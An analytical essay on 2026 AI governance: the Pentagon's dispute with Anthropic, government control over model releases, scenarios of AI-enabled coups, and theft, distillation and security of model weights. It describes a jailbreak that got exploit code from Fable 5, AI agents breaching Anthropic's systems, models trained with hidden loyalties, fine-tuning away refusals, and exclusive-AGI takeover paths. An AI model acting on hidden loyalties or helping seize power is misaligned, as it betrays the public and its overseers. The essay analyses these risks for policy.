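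On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon shut a company out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because a company can hardly be both a danger to national security and essential to it.

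Amodei refused. He had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On February 27, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth forbade defence contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. In early March, he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

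The restrictions existed only in the contract, which made them weaker than the dispute suggests. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it relied on the military to keep its word. Hegseth objected even to this, telling Anthropic that the Pentagon's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over it. The dispute did not immediately end the military's use of Claude. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

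### Conflicting court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, one for each law. In California, Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26, as CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* reports. On August 27, she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic had no access to Claude once it was running on a national security system, and that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not "trust" a company that had been so hostile in the press. Lin noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic right after designating it, which is inconsistent with suspecting the company of sabotage.

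The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, took the opposite view of the designation under the other law. In April, it refused to suspend the designation during the case. It weighed the financial harm to "a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). On September 25, it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

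The law in that case covers suppliers that may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that this applies only to suppliers with bad intentions. The majority disagreed, and thought it enough that Anthropic trains Claude and could in theory change it through updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the military considered authorised, as the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports. In another passage, quoted in Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas worries that models could shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations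 to fail.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly enforces limits on its product is not the kind of supply chain risk this law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The two laws are worded differently, so both courts could be right about what each law permits. But the courts also disagree about why the government acted. Lin found that it had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that it had acted because the contract talks failed.

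Katsas's concern about reliability is fair, since a commander needs to know before a battle what a model will refuse to do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues on similar grounds that a supplier of critical AI should not keep control over lawful military uses. The Pentagon could have solved this problem by buying from another supplier, which Lin said it was free to do. The designation goes further by restricting what the Pentagon's contractors may use. Because every AI developer trains its own models and can change them, the majority's reasoning would let the Pentagon designate any developer whose terms it disliked.

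On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

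Two days after the government's filing, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The limits he described are much broader than the two restrictions described in the California ruling.

### The executive order of June 2

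While the lawsuits continued, Mythos Preview's hacking ability gave the White House a reason to make a broader policy. Trump planned to sign an executive order on May 21 but backed out because he feared it would hurt American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Officials then reportedly cut the government's early-access period from 90 days to 30 to satisfy the industry, and Trump signed a similar order on June 2.

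The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave government agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack and to set a threshold. The director of the NSA decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing AI models.

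The order is voluntary, but it asks for more than President Biden's 2023 order did. Biden required developers of very large models to notify the government before training them and to share safety test results. He did not ask for the models themselves. Trump cancelled Biden's order when he took office.

Classifying the tests and the threshold makes it harder for developers to train models to score just below the threshold, and for hostile states to learn which abilities worry American officials. But it also means that developers can't plan releases around the threshold, and outsiders can't check whether the NSA treats all companies alike.

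Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, though Crowell & Moring and many press reports describe them as a review before public release. The article adds that the order neither defines these partners nor limits how long they may have exclusive access. The order also sets no date for public access. A government and a developer could therefore agree to restrict an AGI to a small group indefinitely and still comply with the order.

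Other parts of the order address problems that Project Glasswing exposed. Trump told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. He also ordered a clearinghouse in which government and industry would check software flaws, decide which to fix first and distribute the repairs. These measures could make early access much more useful to the public if small organisations receive the tools.

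### The order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after disclaiming any power to license models, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials had first tried to persuade the company to pause the release, according to an Axios account quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. When that failed, the Commerce Department used export controls.

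Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter's ban on use by foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, took effect immediately. Because the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

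Transformer argues that officials expected this and used a rule about foreigners to take the models away from Americans too. An unnamed official's comments to Axios support that reading. The official said Fable 5 had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own security systems, which might take a few weeks. In effect, the government gave itself a defender-first window after the public already had the model.

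The government's letter did not explain the danger. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws, and all eight models that Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the code.

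Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but anyone with access to those models could repeat the test. If the result is correct, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. The government may have been more worried about what a broader jailbreak would expose, since Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards. But no one had found such a jailbreak, and officials published no evidence of one. Anthropic says government testers at CAISI later agreed that both its old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

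On June 26, the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside computing power for government research. The Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Some of this cooperation had begun before June, but Anthropic promised the kind of early access that the June 2 order had described as voluntary while the government was keeping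 the company's best products off the market.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

The government asked OpenAI, rather than ordering it, not to open GPT-5.6 to everyone yet, so on June 26 the company launched the model to a small group of partners. OpenAI shared the partners' details with the government, according to TechCentral. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." His complaint implies that officials influenced the choice of partners. OpenAI has not said publicly whether officials approved each customer or only received a list.

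On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). By then OpenAI, which had just seen what happened to Anthropic, had waited almost two weeks for permission that no law required.

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In November, it was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

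The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result a licensing system in all but name. Analysts on the right had reached the same conclusion earlier. On June 26, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. The August framework may have answered that question for the companies that helped write it, but a start-up that wasn't involved still can't look up the answer.

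### Should officials be able to stop a release?

A developer earns money from releasing a model, while other people bear most of the harm if the release goes wrong. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, only Anthropic's own staff had to be convinced that its safeguards were adequate. A government can consider everyone's losses, and it may know about weaknesses in military networks or power grids that it cannot safely describe to a company. It can also hold back every developer in the country at once, so a cautious company doesn't lose customers to a reckless one.

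Both companies accept part of this argument, and they object far more to unpredictable control than to control itself. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law and based on technical facts. It later said the same rules should apply to all leading developers. OpenAI agreed to the limited launch of GPT-5.6 as a short-term step but did not want such government control to become permanent. Yet according to Just Security, an OpenAI executive told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations because no single lab should decide alone.

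The June order had few of the features they asked for. The government gave Anthropic no written reasons or published standard, and it acted after hundreds of millions of people already had access. It used a law meant to keep technology from foreigners, and it was fighting Anthropic in court at the time. Transformer, which supports government oversight of dangerous models, called the result the worst version of a licensing system.

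It is hard to tell how much the order had to do with the Pentagon dispute. Officials also held back GPT-5.6, though OpenAI had no public feud with them, so their worry about hacking was probably real. They also restored Fable 5 within three weeks, which a government trying to destroy Anthropic would not have done. But the evidence that Anthropic describes was too weak to justify a complete shutdown, and Hegseth had already tried to cut the company off from much of its business. A transparent process would have let outsiders judge the motive. When the process is secret, a company on bad terms with the government has good reason to suspect punishment, even if officials are acting in good faith.

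Secrecy also makes favouritism easy. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and denying the Democrats that status. Officials could also delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Nobody has shown that either has happened. A party denied an ordinary model could use another that was nearly as good, but if there were only one AGI, the favoured party alone would have the equivalent of thousands of tireless strategists, lawyers and programmers.

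The think tank wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. This would answer most of the objections to the June order, but court review is slow. Anthropic filed its lawsuits in March and was still fighting one of them in November. A developer's lead might last only four months, so a court could easily rule on who may use the first AGI only after several others exist. To work, the law would need to set deadlines of days and let judges see classified evidence.

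### How exclusive access could help a few people seize power

The most serious objection to controlled access is that someone who has AGI when nobody else does could use it to take over the government. Better procedures would not remove this objection. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest version of the argument.

Anyone who wants to seize power today needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers and officials have to carry out illegal orders, and technicians have to keep the networks running. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. AI that can do their jobs would remove this protection, and Davidson and colleagues describe three ways someone could use it to seize power. A head of state or a general could replace people with AI systems that obey only them. Leaders of an AI company could sell the military systems trained with a secret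 loyalty, and these systems would pass every test and act on the loyalty later. Or a small group with exclusive access to the best AI could use it for hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design, and build up its power until nobody could stop it.

The last of these follows most directly from restricting an AGI. The group would not need an army of robots at the start. Suppose a president's staff and a few executives have the only AGI for six months and run 100,000 copies. Some copies read opponents' private messages, others look for legal grounds to remove officials who object, and others break into election systems. Each step might look like ordinary politics or an ordinary leak, and opponents would have to work out what was happening without comparable help.

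In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, explains why executives and officials might work together. He expects a company's leaders to hide an AGI for some months while it automates their research, because they would fear a public backlash, competitors and being shut down by the government. A whistleblower could ruin them if the president didn't already know. But if they had told the president first and asked for help keeping the technology from China, the president would see the whistleblower as a traitor. A few dozen people would then decide whether the system was safe and what to use it for.

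These people wouldn't have to be villains. Kokotajlo suggests they might have made reckless decisions and be afraid of going on trial once they gave up control. They could ask the AGI how to avoid a trial, and each answer would take them a little further from the law. Kokotajlo also thinks such a small group would probably miss signs that the AGI had goals of its own, because they would be in a hurry, have few outside critics, and want to believe their safety work had succeeded.

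An AGI trained to refuse to help with a coup might do so, but the people in this scenario control the weights, and fine-tuning can remove refusals for very little money. Time is a more important limit. If a competitor is four months behind, the plotters have four months, unless their AGI improves itself quickly or they use their influence over the government to hold the competitor back. Officials showed in June that they could take a model off the market within hours.

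In 2026, Anthropic, the most advanced American developer, was suing the government and told the public about Mythos itself, so the two were not conspiring. But their dispute was over two of the abilities that would be most useful in a coup, watching the whole population and using force without soldiers who might refuse. The Pentagon said it wanted only lawful uses, and there is no evidence that it planned anything else. But a limit to lawful uses offers little protection during a coup, because the people giving the orders also decide what is lawful.

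### Would the proposed remedies have worked in 2026?

Davidson and colleagues want developers to set and enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best models with several independent groups. They want governments to buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. Anthropic had rules against misuse, but it couldn't enforce them, and the government punished it for insisting on them. Rules trained into the model itself would be harder to ignore, but they would also strengthen the Pentagon's complaint that a private company was deciding what the military could do. If Congress had written the same two limits into law, officials could not have described them as one company's veto.

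Checks for secret loyalties might have helped both sides. The Pentagon said it feared Anthropic would tamper with Claude, and an inspection by experts both sides trusted could have addressed that fear. It could not have settled the matter completely, because nobody can yet reliably read a model's intentions from its weights. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque models, which shows how little anyone could verify about any of them.

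Buying from several suppliers protects a government against a disloyal company, but it does much less to protect citizens from their government. Hegseth could dismiss Anthropic's objections because, as he said, he had many other suppliers that had never raised them. The first developer of AGI would have no competitors that could replace it, so its refusal would be harder to dismiss. For the same reason, officials would be more tempted to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to cooperate.

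Kokotajlo proposes that companies be open about the system without publishing its weights. They would publish how capable their internal models are and explain why they consider them safe. They would also let employees discuss this freely and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model they use internally. He grants that some hostile groups would learn useful things sooner, but thinks China would find out anyway, as the Soviet Union found out about the atomic bomb while most of Congress knew nothing.

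In 2026, Anthropic published what Mythos could do, and Altman said publicly that officials had asked him to limit GPT-5.6, so critics at least knew what to criticise. But the NSA's threshold and the August framework stayed secret, and the June 12 order would have cut off any foreign researcher studying Fable 5 or Mythos 5. One reader of Kokotajlo's essay objected that knowing about an AGI doesn't give people any power over it, and that the government would notice and take over if a developer tried to let the public decide the system's goals. Publicity can warn courts, lawmakers and employees while they can still act, but it only helps if they do.

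*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes spreading ownership instead. One or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to people, pension funds and governments worldwide, including rival states, perhaps with a 20% limit for any one country. The home government would still regulate safety, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company would also place data centres in several countries to make seizure harder. Influential people everywhere would then lose money if a government broke its promise, and rival states could share in the profits without winning the race.

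Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than a national project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who are not American. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). The coefficient is about 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's shares, and would be 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. The difference is small. Bostrom's model also allows special shares with up to a thousand votes each, so control could be much more concentrated than profit.

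Shared ownership would not have prevented the June 12 order. Under Bostrom's model, the home government can still block a product, and he expects it might restrict sales abroad and even at home. A foreign shareholder would have kept a claim on Anthropic's profits but lost access to Fable 5 like everyone else. Influential owners don't always protect a company either. Amazon had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, but Amazon's researchers wrote the report that led to the order.

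Bostrom's model fits the Pentagon dispute slightly better. Hegseth's threat to force Anthropic to provide Claude on his terms came close to the kind of seizure that Bostrom wants to deter. Anthropic had no public shareholders at the time. It went public on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). The next day, with the shares already falling, Michael repeated on television that the company was a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker reports that Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, complained about the timing. This is the sort of pressure Bostrom has in mind, but it was only one complaint, and the Pentagon did not change its position.

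Shares offer the least protection against a coup. The plotters would only need to run the model for a few months while nobody else had it. They could do this without owning the company or taking anything from its shareholders, who might not find out until afterwards. Bostrom himself notes that Harry Truman, as vice president, did not know about the Manhattan Project until Roosevelt died. Outside shareholders would have less right to know such a secret than a vice president. To limit what insiders could do, the company would also have to let outsiders use the AGI, including the courts, the opposition and other governments.

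## Theft, copying and spying at AI companies

People who are refused access to a closed AGI have a reason to steal it, no matter who controls access. A leading model's weights can save a rival billions of dollars in development. Because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place, the developer may never find out. The developer can still use the model after a theft, but it has lost its lead and any control over what the copy does.

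### What a thief gets

Someone who steals the weights gets all the capabilities the model had on the day of the theft and can use them without the developer's monitoring. The thief still needs chips to run the model and doesn't get the next version.

A rival that steals training methods doesn't get a model it can run straight away, but with enough chips, data and staff it can use them to build its own model and keep improving it. Methods are also harder to guard than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), by the American research organisation RAND, explains that a company can't keep them all in one place because they are spread across code, documents, messages and what employees know. A short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal a method.

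Distillation gives a rival only part of the leading model's ability, mainly the skills that the rival's questions covered. The rival also needs a capable model of its own to start from and access to the leading one.

Someone who opens an account under a false name gets the same access as any other customer, with the same safeguards, until the developer closes the account. That may be enough for a criminal who wants help with one attack.

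### Leaks, hackers and insiders

The best-known leak of a model's weights happened without a break-in. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan, and people shared the complete model faster than Meta could get copies taken down. The leak revealed little new about how LLaMA was trained, since Meta had already published a paper on that. A developer that gave an AGI's weights to a few trusted partners would face the same danger, because any of them could leak the file.

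Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). Executives told the staff and the board about the breach that April, but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual and had taken nothing about customers or partners. The public found out in July 2024.

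Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says the documents described Google's AI chips, the cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They would help someone build the machines that train AI, but they did not include a finished model. Ding told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, about 19 months after he began copying them, while he still worked at Google.

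In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, while copying the files, that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The theft convictions stood, and on September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, as NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The case is good evidence that one employee can take a great deal before anyone stops him, but weak evidence about what foreign governments are doing.

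On October 9, 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer and accused him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. A team that searches OpenAI's offices for surveillance equipment had found the device on September 30, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026). The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* reports that someone had plugged it into the back of a television about two days earlier and that its data was encrypted. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. The criminal complaint doesn't explain why he might have wanted recordings, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty,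 according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (November 2026).

Also in October, the security start-up Cathedral told Anthropic that it had broken into the company's business systems. Cathedral was taking part in a programme in which Anthropic pays outsiders who find flaws in its security. After Cathedral's human researchers had tried for several days and failed, its AI agents found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details, internal messages and contact details for some customers and partners, but not source code or model weights.

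Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of this activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. It accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules and exaggerating the danger to national security. Inc. Russia, summarising The Washington Post, reports that the messages included discussions of Anthropic's advanced models. It adds that Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. Cathedral sells cybersecurity to federal agencies and benefits from alarm about weak defences, but Anthropic confirmed that the intrusion happened.

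The hacker in 2023, the alleged recording at OpenAI and Cathedral's agents all involved conversations between employees, which is how RAND expects secrets about methods to leak. No outsider took the weights of a leading closed model in any of these cases. Companies may guard their weights better than their conversations. But a careful thief might leave no trace, and a company that discovered a theft might keep quiet about it, as OpenAI did for more than a year about a much smaller one.

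### Distillation through false accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought it through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers.

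That comes to fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts probably looked ordinary alone. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. Hundreds of them had sent tens of thousands of similar requests, all aimed at skills such as programming and using software tools. DeepSeek's accounts also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which helps teach another model to reason. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

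Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses and other technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It says other companies saw the same activity in some cases. Its public account doesn't include the records, so outsiders can't check them. Anthropic also used the post to argue for limits on chip exports to China. None of the three companies it accused had publicly responded when TechInformed covered the accusation. OpenAI made a similar complaint that month, telling a House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its restrictions to collect its models' answers, according to Just Security.

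If the accusation is correct, the companies got the models' answers but not their weights or code. The answers are far too little text to train a leading model. Even if Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens each, they would total 17 billion tokens, and developers train large models on trillions. The answers could still make a big difference late in training, when a model that already has broad knowledge learns to carry out long tasks. Distillation therefore helps a company most when it is already close behind the leaders.

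### Did Moonshot copy Fable 5?

The accusation became more serious after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. On July 22, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. He said the company had built an internal platform that switched between routes to American models to avoid detection (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*).

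Moonshot's head of business, Huang Zhenxin, had denied similar rumours the day before. udn's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude* reports that he credited K3's performance to the company's own inventions, including a training method that he said got as much out of 20 trillion tokens as older methods got out of 40 trillion. After Kratsios's post, a Moonshot employee joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on July 1 and K3 on July 15. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes the employee and AI experts who complained that officials had given no evidence. Some of the experts pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's answers, so distillation may break a company's terms of service without being theft of intellectual property.

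The timing makes it very unlikely that Fable was the main source of K3's abilities, but it doesn't rule out a smaller contribution. Fable 5 had also been on sale for three days in June, and Moonshot could have collected answers during both periods and used them in the last stage of training. That schedule would have been tight. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes an anonymous commentator who says K3 was already in internal tests by April or May, which would have made it even tighter. Moonshot could more easily have used answers from the older Claude models named in Anthropic's February account.

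K3 sometimes identifies itself as Claude, which is some evidence that it was distilled from Claude. Ryan Greenblatt found that it did so in a significant share of its answers, according to the Russian news site The Insider (2026). A distilled model might well do this, but so might a model trained on some of the many Claude conversations people have posted online. Claude's answers plausibly contributed to K3, but no public evidence shows how much.

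A developer could prevent this kind of copying by not letting outsiders query its AGI. If it sells hosted access instead, it has to detect which customers are distilling the model. Anthropic says it has responded by checking customers' identities more carefully, sharing signs of distillation with other companies, and looking for ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training.

### Which attackers can a company stop?

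Companies need different defences against amateur hackers and intelligence agencies. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND describe five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack model weights and estimated which attackers could use them, according to a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study.

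| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

A first AGI would probably need SL5, since few targets would matter more to a rival state. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes attackers at this level as having a state's resources and methods years ahead of those publicly known. A company can't test itself against methods it doesn't know about, so it would struggle to confirm that it had reached SL5.

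Leading companies do not publicly state their security levels, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI on protecting data centres and model weights. The speaker said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, though this was becoming less common. Laptops are much easier to steal from than a guarded data centre.

Anthropic has published more about its security than most AI companies. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stronger protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4. They are meant to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, roughly the attackers in SL3, but not a determined state. A critic argues in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that they probably fall short even of that. Anthropic's weights sit on computers owned by cloud companies, some of which compete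 with it, so the weights can be no safer than those companies make them. Anthropic's answer relied on a policy change that excludes sophisticated insiders from the attackers it promises to stop. The change may answer the charge that Anthropic broke a promise, but it doesn't make the weights any safer from the cloud companies' own staff.

### Anthropic's measures in 2026

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, according to Fortune (2026). Limiting outbound traffic helps because the weights of a large model are slow to transfer when bandwidth is restricted. K3's weights take up about 1.5 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second office connection could send in less than four hours. If only 10 gigabytes a day could leave the cluster, the transfer would take 150 days, giving defenders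 much longer to notice it. The same limit would do little to protect a training method that can be described on one page.

In November, Anthropic said it had set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It planned to move more of its research into similar clusters to protect its methods. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and replacing outside software with its own. Fixing so many problems suggests both real effort and weak security at the start, but the total doesn't show how many of them could have exposed the weights or how many problems remain.

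Anthropic said it delayed training its next model from November to January, partly to protect the weights. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original schedule, so they can't confirm the delay. It concedes that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. That makes the delay credible, but outsiders still can't judge whether the new defences work.

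### What strong security costs

Security takes time from research. Anthropic warned investors that training delays could cost it revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). If a company four months ahead of its rivals spent six weeks on security, it would use up about a third of its lead. Afterwards, its researchers might work more slowly, because they could no longer copy a model to a convenient machine or discuss a new method with the whole company. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* therefore calls for rules designed to preserve productivity. People are also tempted to look for ways around rules that get in their way.

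Companies could check employees more strictly. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that spies might get hired under false names and that outsiders might pressure employees to share secrets, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But US law doesn't let a company like OpenAI refuse to hire people because of their nationality, as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser explains, and policy researchers think that excluding foreign talent would seriously slow American AI research. A nationality rule would also miss citizens willing to sell secrets.

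Protecting secrets makes outside scrutiny harder too. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let independent evaluators work inside the companies. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes this but says the evaluators haven't received the full access that employees have, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Kokotajlo's proposal to let at least ten thousand outside researchers use each internal model would create many more accounts for spies to target. The researchers could study the model on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights, but some would inevitably learn things the developer wants to keep secret.

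On the day of the October arrest, OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and the researchers published a letter about their dismissal, according to The Straits Times. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, strict secrecy rules also make it riskier for employees to warn outsiders about a dangerous system. A developer could reduce this risk by giving employees a protected way to report to an independent body, without letting them publish the secrets themselves.

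Private companies may be unable to reach SL5 without a government's help. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by the RAND study's lead author, Nevo, proposes a national effort to get there. A government can warn a company about foreign operations it has detected by spying, and it can investigate people in ways a private employer can't. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes legal duties for leading developers, including regular tests of their defences and protection against internal and external threats. But an agency that helped guard an AGI would know where the weights were and how the defences worked, so it would be well placed to demand access or to take the system without asking.

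### Is theft inevitable?

Zuckerberg has argued that keeping models closed won't keep them from China, because technology companies are easy targets for spies. Even if he is right about the spies, the timing of a theft matters a great deal. Suppose a state's hackers have a 10% chance of getting the weights each month. They will almost certainly succeed within five years, but the developer has a 66% chance of keeping them out throughout a four-month lead. Reducing the monthly chance to 2% through better security raises that to 92%. Nobody knows the real figures, but the example shows how security can be worth having even if it will eventually fail. There is much less to gain from stealing the model once other companies have equally good ones, and especially once someone publishes one.

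Defences that can't stop the most capable states can still stop criminals and less capable states. A spy agency would probably keep a stolen AGI to itself instead of publishing it. In Commey's terms, theft is one way sophisticated adversaries find a substitute, and security lowers their success rate without affecting defenders who wouldn't steal.

These delays are shorter if the developer starts on its defences late. If someone stole a copy in the first week, the developer would lose nearly its whole lead, so the defences need to be ready before training ends. The methods need protection even earlier, because researchers know them before the model exists. Cathedral's 12 hours are also a warning that AI agents can find weak points faster, although the agents reached business systems and not the weights. An AGI could find and repair such weak points for its developer, but an attacker could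 use a slightly weaker system to search for the ones it missed.

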